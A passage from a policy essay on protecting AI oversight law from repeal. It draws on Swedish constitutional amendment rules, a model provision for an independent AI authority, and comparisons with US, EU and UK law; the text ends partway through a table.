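| Debates | The Riksdag may limit the number and length of speeches | The limits themselves |

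According to the government's bill, which the parliamentary Committee on the Constitution endorsed, the special procedure exists mainly to protect the minority in parliament. One main provision, for example, lets 115 members force an extra meeting during a break. The procedure is less demanding than the one for fundamental law, because the notice periods do not apply and a minority cannot demand a referendum.

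The rule on speeches is a good pattern for AI thresholds because it makes the power to set a limit hard to remove but the number easy to adjust. The rule on the Riksdag's board is riskier to copy because a simple majority can change the board's size. If the same were true of an AI authority, a government could add enough members to outvote the existing ones without dismissing anyone.

Fundamental law sometimes fixes such numbers for this or a similar reason. It sets the membership of the central bank's General Council at eleven. From April 2027, each of Sweden's two highest courts must have between 12 and 20 permanent judges, and the government may appoint one only when the court requests it. A range allows ordinary adjustments but limits how much a majority can change the number.

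### A protected statute on churches

An act can have special protection without being fundamental law or part of the Riksdag Act. Chapter 8 of *The Instrument of Government* gives this protection to legislation on religious communities and on the principles behind the Church of Sweden. The Riksdag must regulate these subjects by an act of law, and it must follow the special procedure to adopt, amend or repeal such an act.

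The 2026 reform replaces the old two-election rule for the fundamental laws but keeps it for the church legislation. The government saw no reason to change this protection, and every consulted body that commented agreed, including the Church of Sweden. After April 2027 the Riksdag will still be able to amend the church legislation by two majorities of those voting, with an election between them, or by a single decision with three quarters of those voting and at least 175 members in favour.

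Parliament could give an AI act the same status by adding AI oversight to the list in Chapter 8. That change would itself be a constitutional amendment, so it would need 233 votes at the second decision. Afterwards, parties that agreed on an urgent correction to the act could make it in one vote. The act would rank below fundamental law, so it would not override Sweden's media laws or other basic rights.

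The rules for amending the church legislation set no notice period and no deadline for the first decision. If an AI act had the same status, a narrow majority could repeal it within weeks by voting just before an election, keeping its seats, and voting again afterwards.

### The twelve-month hold

Chapter 2 of the Instrument of Government contains a less demanding procedure that does not require an election. If a bill limits certain rights, such as freedom of expression, assembly or movement, ten members can request a delay of at least twelve months from the day the first committee report on the bill reaches the chamber. The Riksdag can still reject the bill during that time, or pass it immediately if five sixths of those voting agree (291 members in a full chamber). After the delay, a simple majority is enough.

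Some bills are exempt from the hold, including those that only extend an existing law by up to two years and those that concern only house searches or prison sentences for a specific act. The Committee on the Constitution decides whether the hold applies to a given bill. The hold does not apply when the country is at war or in immediate danger of war.

The hold protects people from new limits on their rights, so it does not cover the repeal of AI duties. It could even slow AI regulation. A ban on publishing the weights of certain models might count as a limit on freedom of expression, and ten members could then ask for a year's delay.

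A similar hold on bills that weaken AI oversight would have one clear advantage over the two-election rule, because its length would not depend on the election calendar. Colorado's replacement law, introduced in May 2026, would have had to wait until about May 2027 under a twelve-month hold and until January 2029 under the Swedish amendment rule. The smallest party in the Riksdag elected in September 2026, the Liberals, has 19 seats, so every party could start the hold by itself.

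The weakness of a hold is that a determined majority can wait it out. A government elected in September could pass its repeal by the end of the following year. A hold gives opponents, journalists and the agency time to show what the repeal would do, but the government doesn't have to face voters before repealing the law.

### How Sweden protects independent bodies

An AI authority created by ordinary statute would already have some independence. Under Chapter 12 of the Instrument of Government, neither the Riksdag nor any other public authority may decide how an agency rules in a particular case that concerns the application of law or the use of public power over an individual. A minister therefore could not order the authority to approve a particular company's model. But the government normally appoints the heads of its agencies, and the Riksdag could repeal the statute.

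For a few bodies, fundamental law also protects the people in charge.

| Body | Who chooses its leaders | When they can be dismissed against their will | Other protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riksbank, the central bank | The Riksdag elects the General Council, which appoints the Executive Board | The council may dismiss a board member only for gross negligence or for no longer meeting the requirements of the post | It may not seek or take instructions on monetary policy and its other basic tasks |
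| National Audit Office | The Riksdag elects the Auditors General | Same grounds, by three quarters of those voting and at least 175 members | They decide what to audit, how, and what to conclude |
| Parliamentary ombudsmen | The Riksdag | By the same majority, from 1 January 2027, if they lose the Riksdag's confidence | They have access to the records of courts and agencies |
| Courts administration, from 1 April 2027 | A board appoints the head | The Riksdag may remove a board member for serious neglect or other exceptional reasons, by the same majority | Current or former permanent judges form a majority of the board |

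The courts administration is the closest model for an AI authority because it is a working agency, not mainly an auditor of the state. It handles budgets, premises and computer systems for about 80 courts and other bodies. The Riksdag's Committee on the Constitution explains that including the agency in the Instrument of Government makes it harder for the Riksdag or the government to change it substantially without a constitutional amendment. Only the committee can ask the Riksdag to remove a member of the agency's board.

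The new constitutional article does not settle who appoints the board, and it leaves further rules about the agency's leadership to ordinary law. Ruotsi reports that the plan excludes representatives of the government and parliament from the board, but that exclusion is not in the article. A later majority could therefore change how members are chosen, as long as most of them were current or former judges. An AI authority would have no equally well-defined profession to draw on, so its appointment rules would matter more.

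The government and its critics also disagreed about whether the courts administration should come under the government or the Riksdag, the two options for a Swedish agency. The Administrative Court in Stockholm wanted it under the Riksdag, to keep it as far as possible from the executive. The government replied that the Riksdag's own agencies have special functions, mostly auditing or monetary policy, and that running an organisation with about 400 employees would not suit the Riksdag. It added that the Riksdag can limit the government's control of any agency by law. Political scientists at Stockholm University made the opposite objection, that a government cannot answer for an agency it does not control. The government accepted that more independence reduces its responsibility, but said that it would still answer for the powers it kept.

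This last objection applies strongly to AI. If an independent authority approves a model that then causes serious harm, voters may have nobody to punish at the next election. But ministers who can overrule the authority can also stop an inspection that embarrasses them or a company they favour. Sweden handles this problem in its courts by protecting the leadership and leaving much of the rest to ordinary law.

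The bill sent to Konstitutionsutskottet gives another reason for caution about a single powerful body. In Sweden, separate agencies appoint judges, discipline them and administer the courts. The committee that drafted the reform thought this division could make it harder for a future government or parliament to increase its influence over the courts. Likewise, a country could let one agency set AI testing standards and another inspect developers, so that capturing one would not be enough to control both functions. This would slow decisions and require both agencies to find scarce technical staff.

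### The dispute over tiers

When the government proposed requiring a two-thirds majority for every constitutional amendment, several of the bodies it consulted, including the social science faculty at Lund University and the political scientists at Stockholm, wanted the requirement only for the provisions that matter most to democracy. The political scientists at Uppsala thought the proposal favoured stability too heavily over adapting to a changing society, and asked for further study. Centrum för rättvisa, a public-interest law firm, pointed to the two media laws, whose detailed rules would normally be in a statute. According to Ruotsi, an expert on the drafting committee also criticised the uniform rule.

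The Sweden Democrats took up this criticism. Rubbestad (2025), in *med anledning av prop. 2024/25:165 Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende*, asked the government to work out exactly which provisions were central enough to need a qualified majority. In their reservation to the committee's report, he and Lindahl suggested requiring a qualified majority for the central democratic rules and a simple majority for everything else, but they did not list the articles.

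The government gave several reasons for refusing to protect some provisions more strongly than others. The fundamental laws work together, so it is hard to call one part more important than another. A tiered system would require someone to go through every provision in all four laws, and parties might later disagree about which procedure a particular amendment needed. The law faculty at Uppsala added that singling out some provisions could change how people view the rest's status as superior law. The government also worried about judicial review, in which Swedish courts set aside rules that conflict with fundamental law. It would be unclear how stronger protection for some articles affected cases involving the others.

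The government accepted that the media laws need frequent amendment because they are so detailed, for instance to adapt provisions tied to a particular technology. But it agreed with the newspaper publishers' association that this detail helps protect freedom of expression at every step. In the government's view, experience from recent decades gave no reason to expect that a two-thirds rule would block necessary changes.

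Ruotsi writes that the government "brushes these concerns away". The government's reply is weaker than it sounds, because Sweden already makes some provisions harder to amend than others. The Riksdag Act has two levels, and the church legislation is easier to amend than the constitution. The government's best point is that sorting hundreds of old provisions, written without tiers in mind, would be a large job and would start many arguments.

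A new AI law would be easier to sort because its drafters could decide each provision's level as they wrote it. They could also put the levels in different kinds of law, with the authority in the constitution, the duties in a statute and the numbers in delegated rules. All constitutional provisions would still have equal rank, which answers the objection from Uppsala's lawyers, but disputes over which procedure applies would remain.

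### A model provision

The following text is for the Instrument of Government. It would need 233 votes at the second decision, and so would its repeal.

The protected provisions could establish a public authority to supervise advanced AI systems, led by a nine-member board that appoints its head. The Riksdag would elect one board member each year for a nine-year term. Only the Riksdag could remove a board member who did not wish to leave, and only for serious neglect or other exceptional reasons, with the support of three quarters of those voting and more than half of all its members. The authority would decide which developers and systems to examine and could demand the information and access it needed, and no other public authority could instruct it how to decide. An act of law would set out developers' duties and when they begin. Under that act, the authority would set technical thresholds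 and test methods, and it would have to publish its reasons at least three months before making a change that freed any system from a duty. If ten members of the Riksdag requested it, a bill that removed or narrowed a duty, or brought its total postponement to more than twelve months, would have to wait twelve months unless five sixths of those voting supported it. This rule would apply to a bill unless five sixths of the members of the Committee on the Constitution found that the bill fell outside it.

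Most of this has a Swedish precedent. The board and its protection from dismissal follow the courts administration, the freedom to choose what to examine follows the Auditors General, and the ban on instructions follows the Riksbank. The yearly elections are an addition to these precedents. In a four-year term, a majority could normally fill four of the nine seats, one short of control, though deaths or resignations could give it more.

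The provision protects the authority and its access to developers. It doesn't protect any particular duty permanently, but it requires a year's notice before a duty is changed. Listing the duties in the clause would make them more secure, but their wording could not then be changed until after at least one election.

### Four changes under the model

| Change | Who decides | Support needed | Shortest wait |
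| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise a compute threshold | The authority | A decision by the authority | Three months |
| Add a prohibition | The Riksdag | Simple majority | None beyond ordinary law-making |
| Postpone a duty by up to twelve months in total | The Riksdag | Simple majority | None beyond ordinary law-making |
| Postpone a duty for longer | The Riksdag | Simple majority, or five sixths to avoid the hold | Twelve months, if ten members request it |
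| Abolish the authority | Two successive Riksdags | 175 votes, then 233 | About ten and a half months |

The authority might raise a compute threshold because models just above the old one had become common and harmless. It would publish its reasons, and critics would have three months to respond. It could lower the threshold immediately if it wanted to catch more efficient models.

It matters that the text names the AI authority, because under the ordinary rules in Chapter 8 the Riksdag authorises the government to make detailed rules and can allow it to pass that power to an agency. A government could instead keep the power and raise the threshold above anything developers were likely to train. The Riksbank is an exception because the Riksdag can authorise it directly, and the model treats the AI authority the same way. Parliament could still write its own threshold into the act, but a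 higher one would narrow a duty, so ten members could hold the bill.

Under the model provision, a new ban, such as one on AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, would pass like any other law. The existing hold on rights-limiting bills might still delay it if it restricted freedom of expression. Ten members can invoke either rule, so a bill that replaced an old duty with a new ban could be delayed both for regulating too much and for regulating too little.

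The twelve-month allowance for postponing a duty is modelled on the hold on rights-limiting bills, which exempts short extensions of existing laws. Without the allowance, a year's wait would block most postponements, because the duty would begin before parliament could vote. Colorado's five-month delay in 2025 would have fallen within it. The limit applies to the total delay, so a majority can't postpone a duty by eleven months every year. For the same reason, the act must set the starting dates itself rather than leave them to the government.

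**Abolishing the authority** would need a constitutional amendment. If the government times it well, the procedure can take less than the twelve months that a single duty might have to wait, but few coalitions will have the 233 votes required. It is less clear whether a merger would need an amendment. Parliament could combine the authority with the telecommunications regulator, for example, by ordinary law and argue that "a public authority" still supervised AI. The merged agency would need the same board and powers, and its members would keep their protection from dismissal, but AI might become a small part of its work. To prevent this, a drafter could add that the authority may have no other main task. Budget and staffing pressure could also weaken the authority without a merger.

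### Who decides what counts as weakening

The hold in the model is one-way and slows only bills that weaken a duty. Sweden has a few rules of this type. Ten members of parliament can delay a bill that limits certain rights but not one that extends them. From April 2027, parliament may lower the compulsory retirement age for judges only for future appointments, but may raise it without that restriction. According to the Riksdag's list of pending amendments, the new crisis rules let parliament give the government special powers by a qualified majority and withdraw them at any time.

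The Swedish examples all restrain the state by making it harder to limit rights, force out judges or concentrate power in the government. A one-way rule for AI would make it easier to add state powers over companies than to remove them, so the examples support the rule's one-way form more than its use to protect state powers. Supporters of the rule would have to argue that powerful AI developers can threaten the public in ways that justify the same caution.

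The retirement rule works because everyone can see whether an age has gone up or down, but AI duties have no such scale. Colorado's 2026 law dropped some duties but reached further in some industries, and a privacy group and a law firm judged the result differently. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed some duties and added new bans. A bill might replace testing before release with constant monitoring afterwards, which could be weaker or stronger protection depending on how well the monitoring worked.

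Somebody has to decide before the vote whether a bill would weaken the protected parts of the law. The Committee on the Constitution makes the equivalent decision for bills that limit rights, and the article requires no special majority. If nine of its 17 members can decide, a government with a majority on the committee can declare that its own bill weakens nothing. Under the model, a challenged bill is therefore held unless 15 members agree to exempt it.

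Three committee members can then insist on a delay. The 17 members who took part in the committee's September 2025 decision on the amendment rule included five Social Democrats, five Moderates and two Sweden Democrats. With that attendance, the Social Democrats or the Moderates could have insisted on a delay alone, while the Sweden Democrats would have needed one ally. Members could abuse the power by calling a stricter rule a weaker one, but ten members of the chamber would first have to request the delay, and it would last one year at most. Giving three people this power would be much harder to defend if a wrong ruling meant waiting until after the next election.

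Bodies other than the committee could make this judgment. The AI authority knows the subject best, but it would be ruling on its own powers. The Council on Legislation could give an opinion before the committee decides, although its opinions do not bind parliament. Courts would be involved later, since under Chapter 11 of the Instrument of Government they must not apply a provision if lawmakers disregarded the required procedure in an important respect. A developer's competitor, or someone harmed by an untested model, might use that rule to challenge a repeal that had skipped the hold. The same chapter requires courts to pay particular attention to the Riksdag's position as the people's foremost representative, so they would probably overrule the committee only in a clear case.

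A bill that adds new safeguards but weakens an existing duty needs its own rule. The model delays the whole bill if any part weakens a duty, which gives drafters a reason to put the new safeguards in a separate bill and pass them immediately. That works when the parts are independent. But if parties have traded a new ban for a lighter reporting duty, splitting the bill undermines the deal, because the side that wanted the ban gets it a year earlier and may then stop supporting the lighter duty.

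A one-way rule can also lead a doubtful party to refuse a new duty that it would have tried if it were easy to repeal. Drafters can reduce this problem by giving experimental duties an end date. A duty can expire without a bill, so the hold would not apply, and supporters would have to win a new vote to keep it.

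## How a protected rule can be weakened without being amended

Suppose the Instrument of Government guarantees an authority the power to inspect AI developers, and the authority employs 60 inspectors. A later Riksdag cuts the authority's budget until it can pay only six. The clause is unchanged, but a developer that used to expect an inspection every year can now expect one every ten years.

The two-election rule applies only to votes to change the text of fundamental law. The law's effect also depends on funding, staffing, enforcement, the courts, EU law and, from January 2027, emergency regulations. Many decisions in these areas need far fewer votes than an amendment. Abolishing the authority would take 233 votes at the second decision, but the Riksdag sets the state budget every year by ordinary majority.

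### Money, staff and mandate

The US government's AI testing body changed its name, tasks and leadership within a year and a half, without an act of Congress. The Biden administration had set it up as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

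*AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reports that the new centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence through AI systems from rival countries. It stayed within NIST and became industry's main contact in the government for testing (NIST, 2025). MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. That was a fair reading in June 2025, since the listed risks are among the most serious. But because the risks must be "demonstrable", an official who wants to avoid a subject can always argue that nobody has demonstrated the risk yet.

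The larger changes came in 2026. The table lists each one with the legal protection that might have prevented it. The main source for the events is *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The length of the second director's tenure comes from *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

| When | What happened | Protection that might have prevented it |
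| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired | Dismissal only for serious neglect |
| July 2026 | The next director resigned after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director | A deadline for appointing a permanent director |
| By August 2026 | The centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems | A duty to publish |
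| By November 2026 | Officials received a request to report informally to a White House office | A ban on outside instructions |

The model provision in the previous section includes two of these protections, the limits on dismissal and the ban on instructions. It does not require test results to be published, and the American case suggests that it should, with an exception for results that would help an attacker. The informal reporting to the White House, which two former officials described anonymously, would be hard for any clause to stop. A request to be kept informed is not an order to reach a particular result, and some observers thought the arrangement might bring the centre more influence and money.

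By late October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its technical work had continued. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre, under an agreement from February 2025 that survived both changes of name. Scale tried the test on about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered questions even when they identified that the knowledge could be used for harm. Scale published these results itself, while the centre's own reports remained out of public view.

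None of this required a budget cut. Congress allowed the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same ceiling it had set for 2024. The Associated Press puts that at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. If Obernolte is right about the workload, a legislature can leave such a body underfunded by keeping its budget flat while AI models grow in number and power.

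A Swedish clause would have kept the institute in existence and protected any tasks it listed, but it would not have funded the institute. Drafters could put a sum in the clause, though at 2 per cent inflation a fixed sum loses about a third of its value in twenty years, and raising it would take two votes and an election. They could instead give the authority a constitutional right to charge developers for the cost of its inspections. That would free it from the yearly budget vote, but it would then depend on the companies it inspects for its income and have a reason not to drive them away. The better compromise is probably to let the authority send its budget request straight to the Riksdag and publish it, so that the majority could still refuse but would have to do so openly.

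### Appointments and enforcement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. By law, no more than three of its five commissioners may belong to the same party. In 2024 the commission voted three to two to act against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate detailed customer reviews from very little information. The resulting order barred the company from offering such a service. President Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Congress did not change the ban on deceptive practices, but that December the remaining commissioners set the order aside, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation.

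This may have been a legitimate change of mind. The 2024 dissenters had argued from the start that a tool does not become unlawful because some customers might misuse it. Every regulator must choose its cases, and a new majority may sincerely think the old one chose badly. An outsider who sees only that the number of cases has fallen can't tell whether the regulator has changed its priorities or is trying to make the law ineffective, and a court would find it almost as hard.

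A regulator can also use its interpretation of the law against rules made by other bodies. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI. Under the statement, federal law would displace a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this. Even if EPIC is right, a state that expects a long lawsuit with the federal government may decide not to enforce its law.

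The two-election rule would not have applied to any of these decisions. A Swedish clause could protect board members from dismissal, as Sweden already does for the leaders of some independent bodies, but a hostile majority could still leave seats empty. Under the model provision, the Riksdag elects one of nine board members each year. If it elected nobody for five years, only four members would remain, which might be too few to make decisions. Drafters can prevent this by adding a sentence that keeps each member in office until a successor takes over.

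Non-enforcement is harder to prevent. The model provision lets the board choose which developers to examine, so the board could choose to examine none. A constitutional minimum number of inspections would soon be too high or too low, and the authority could meet it by inspecting the easiest cases. Requiring the authority to report to the Riksdag every year on which developers it examined, which it did not, and why would at least give critics evidence of neglect.

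### What Swedish courts can enforce

Sweden has no constitutional court. Under Chapter 11, article 14 of *The Instrument of Government*, any court that finds a provision in conflict with fundamental law must refuse to apply it. Chapter 12, article 10 puts the same obligation on other public bodies. The refusal decides only the case at hand, and the provision stays in the statute book until the Riksdag repeals it. Until 2011, courts could set aside the Riksdag's acts only if the conflict was manifest. The Riksdag has dropped that condition, but courts still owe it some deference and rarely reject its acts.

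An AI authority would be one of the public bodies that Chapter 12 covers. If the Instrument guaranteed it access to developers' systems and an ordinary act later exempted the largest companies, the authority would have to disregard the exemption and demand access. A company that refused could take the dispute to court, where judges would compare the act with the guarantee. The Swedish system works well in this situation because there is an offending provision, a decision that can be appealed and a party with a reason to appeal it.

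Court review works badly when the state simply fails to enforce a rule. If the authority stops inspecting, or the budget no longer pays for inspections, there is no provision for a court to set aside. There may also be no one who can sue. A person can normally appeal a Swedish agency's decision only if it concerns them and went against them. A developer that escapes inspection has no reason to complain, and the people its model might harm usually don't know they are affected until the harm has happened.

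A climate case shows how hard it can be to challenge state inaction in court. Several hundred young people sued the Swedish state for doing too little to limit climate change. In February 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that their claim could not go to trial as they had framed it. It held that a court can't order the Riksdag or the government to take particular measures, and that individuals must meet strict conditions to bring such a case. It left somewhat more room for associations to sue. An AI clause would give claimants a more specific duty to rely on than the young people had, but they would have the same difficulty showing that missing inspections affected them in particular.

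Constitutional drafters can partly solve this by specifying who may sue. They could let consumer or professional associations challenge a failure to inspect, and let the authority itself challenge a budget too small for its listed tasks. Judges would then have to decide how much supervision is enough, which they have no special knowledge of, and a government could fairly object that parliament should set the state's priorities. A narrower right could entitle its holders only to a decision from the authority, with reasons, on whether it will examine a given system. That would leave less for the courts to decide and still make neglect visible.

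The Council on Legislation can warn parliament earlier. Its judges examine how a draft relates to the fundamental laws and the rest of the legal system, and what problems may arise in applying it. But the council only advises, and the government can disregard it, as it did over the transitional rule for seized computer files. A law still applies even if the council was not consulted. And because the council reviews only draft legislation, it would not comment on an empty board seat or a decision not to inspect.

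### When the EU changes the rules

EU law takes precedence over national law in the fields it covers. The EU's Court of Justice has held since 1964 that national courts must set aside conflicting national rules, and it later extended this to constitutions. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in Sweden without a vote in the Riksdag. When the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, the delay applied in Sweden too. Sweden could influence the result through one minister in the Council and 21 of the 720 seats in the European Parliament.

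A Riksdag that disagreed with the postponement could not simply have turned the postponed duties into Swedish law. According to the AI Act's preamble, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also lets member states give workers more protection when employers use AI, and adopt stricter rules on recognising people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Sweden could therefore probably require employers to assess software that monitors their staff, but it probably could not make medical device manufacturers meet the high-risk duties before the EU's date.

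The same limit applies to a clause in fundamental law. If 233 members of the Riksdag adopted a constitutional duty that the EU had withdrawn and left member states no room to impose, Swedish courts would have to leave the clause unapplied. Under the Instrument of Government, a transfer of power to the EU may not affect the basic principles of Swedish government. A court might rely on that reservation to defend freedom of the press, but it seems unlikely to cover inspections of AI companies.

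EU law also limits the Swedish authority imagined earlier. The AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise how providers of general-purpose models meet the Act's special duties for those models, which are the ones that worry most supporters of AI oversight. The Swedish authority could help the Commission, supervise many other systems and act in fields the EU leaves alone, but it could not take over the Commission's task if the Commission performed it badly.

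The precedence of EU law also has an advantage for supporters of strict rules. A Swedish government that wants weaker AI rules can't repeal the AI Act, however many seats it holds. It would have to persuade the Commission to propose a change, then win a majority in the European Parliament and enough governments in the Council. The Act also requires each country to give its supervisors adequate money and staff, and the Commission can take a country that fails to do so to the Court of Justice. For duties that the EU keeps, the Act therefore protects better against a Swedish majority than a Swedish constitutional clause would, but it gives no protection when the EU itself loosens the rules.

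### The American bill to override state laws

US states are in a similar position, because a valid federal statute overrides state laws and constitutions. In June 2026 Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to an explanatory document from Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models, and would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

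The draft would have replaced them with federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day. The draft also covered incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum.

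Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft would turn today's floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced models, but judged that its broad override would make it do more harm than good as written. An override is harder to judge than a repeal because its effects differ by state. The draft would give new protection to people in states with no AI law. In California, it would replace one set of duties with another, and the state could not add to them for three years.

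The draft did not become law in 2026. In July its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would not affect general laws, rules for those who use AI, protections for minors or the states' own purchasing. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan called instead for keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act by early January 2027, its sponsors must reintroduce it in a House that the Democrats will control.

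The federal government has tried to curb state AI laws without passing a statute. An executive order of 11 December 2025 required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

If Colorado had put its 2024 law in its constitution under a Swedish-style rule, a single act of Congress could still have displaced it as easily as an ordinary state statute. Trahan's revised approach would come closer to protecting such a rule, because states could strengthen the federal protections but not weaken them. However, courts would again have to decide which of two different laws protects people more, and judges across fifty states could disagree.

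### Emergency powers in peacetime

The Riksdag first voted for a constitutional amendment on war and severe crises on 3 December 2025 and gave it final approval on 11 November 2026. From 1 January 2027, if the government needs special powers to issue regulations in a serious peacetime crisis, the Riksdag may grant them by a qualified majority. It may withdraw those powers at any time, according to its official summary, *Strengthened constitutional preparedness (KU8)*.

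Suppose a wave of automated attacks hits Swedish hospitals and power companies, and a developer offers a new AI model that can find and repair the weaknesses. An ordinary act requires months of testing before release, so the government asks the Riksdag for special powers and then suspends the testing duty for this model. Many supporters of the duty might agree, since the attacks are already doing damage. But the government might also suspend the duty for all models and leave the suspension in place after the attacks have stopped.

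The special powers could apparently apply to duties in an ordinary act, their starting dates and the thresholds that an agency sets, if the crisis required it. They would not let the government rewrite fundamental law, because regulations rank below it and courts must refuse to apply a regulation that conflicts with it. A clause in fundamental law that created an AI authority and guaranteed its access to developers would therefore stay in force, although the duties it enforces might be suspended. A Swedish regulation also could not suspend duties under the AI Act, which only the EU can change.

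Johansson reports that critics of the amendment fear it could enable future abuse of power. According to the Riksdag's record, the Green Party entered the only reservation to the committee's report before the final vote. The critics' worry is reasonable, because a government with many seats that wants to avoid a duty has a motive to call an ordinary difficulty a crisis.

The safeguards are strongest against a government with a narrow majority, which can't grant itself the powers and must keep enough of the chamber on its side to hold on to them. They are much weaker against a coalition large enough to grant the powers by itself, because it can decline to withdraw them for as long as it holds together. The amendment also improves the Riksdag's ability to meet in a crisis. If the Riksdag couldn't meet, its right to withdraw the powers would be of little use. The War Delegation, a smaller body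 that can stand in for the whole Riksdag, remains reserved for war and the danger of war, so the full chamber still decides in a peacetime crisis.

The twelve-month hold in the model provision would not stop an emergency regulation from suspending an AI duty, because the hold applies only to bills. Drafters would need a separate sentence making any such suspension lapse after, say, three months unless the Riksdag renews it by the same qualified majority. The authority should also keep its power to inspect during the suspension, so that it can examine models that developers release without the usual tests.

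From April 2027, a Riksdag that wants to remove the emergency amendment from the Instrument of Government will need 233 votes at the second decision.

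## Whether other legislatures can adopt such a rule

Sweden's rule binds later majorities because it is part of the constitution. Copying the wording into an ordinary AI act would give much less protection, because in many countries the next legislature could repeal both the act and the clause protecting it in a single vote.

### A two-election clause in an ordinary act

No British law ranks above an Act of Parliament, so each Parliament can undo what an earlier one did. The leading case, *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), concerned compensation for owners of slum property. A 1919 act had set the terms and declared that conflicting provisions would have no effect. A 1925 act set worse terms for owners, and the Court of Appeal applied the later act. It held that Parliament cannot bind itself on the form that later legislation must take, and that a later act can repeal an earlier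 one simply by contradicting it.

Judges have since qualified this. In *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), the court held that Parliament must use express words to repeal a small group of "constitutional statutes". In *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), some of the judges suggested in passing that Parliament might be able to change its own procedure for a particular subject. A court that took this view might enforce a two-election clause, but no British court has yet refused to apply an act for breaching such a clause.

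The UK Parliament's experience is discouraging. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 let the House of Commons call an early election if two thirds of all its members (434 of 650) voted for one. On 28 October 2019 the government asked for an election and got 299 votes. The next day the Commons passed, by the simple majority required, a short bill that set an election date despite the 2011 act. Few people treated this as a scandal. Parliament repealed the 2011 act in 2022.

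In Britain, the House of Lords can delay most bills from the Commons for about a year, but by convention it does not block what the governing party promised in its manifesto. A government that campaigned on repealing an AI act would meet little resistance there, while one that had never mentioned the idea might have to wait or bargain. This comes close to the Swedish rule's purpose, and it already applies to ordinary legislation.

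The US Supreme Court stated the American version of the principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). Georgia's legislators had sold a huge area of land in 1795, many of them after taking bribes. Voters voted many of them out, and the new legislature cancelled the sale. The court agreed that one legislature can repeal what another has passed, but held that Georgia could not take the land back from people who had since bought it in good faith. That exception would not protect an AI safety law from repeal, because testing duties burden developers and repealing them takes no one's property.

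In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), a case about drug sentences, the US Supreme Court wrote that "statutes enacted by one Congress cannot bind a later Congress". Under an 1871 act, a new law reduces penalties for past offences only if it does so expressly. The court held that a later Congress could depart from that act without using any particular words. A two-election clause in a federal AI act would likewise not bind a later Congress.

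Congress could put the clause in the rules of each chamber instead, but a majority can change those too. The House of Representatives adopted a rule in 1995 requiring three fifths of those voting to raise income tax rates. A Democratic majority dropped it in 2019, and a Republican one restored it in 2023. The Senate's custom of requiring 60 of 100 votes to end debate on most bills has lasted longer. For now, it protects a federal AI statute better than any clause inside the statute could, but it makes such a statute as hard to pass as to repeal.

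In both countries a two-election clause would therefore amount to a public promise. Breaking it might embarrass a government, and having to repeal it openly would at least alert opponents. Stronger protection would require putting the rule in a constitution, which the American states can do and Britain currently cannot.

### Constitutions with an election between the stages

Sweden's neighbours and the Netherlands all place an election in the middle of constitutional amendment. So do a number of American states.

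| Constitution | Before the election | After the election | Referendum | Faster route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland | Majority of votes cast | Two thirds of votes cast | No | Five sixths of votes cast declare the matter urgent, then two thirds adopt it without an election |
| Denmark | Majority of votes cast | Majority of votes cast | Yes, with yes votes from at least 40 per cent of the electorate | None |
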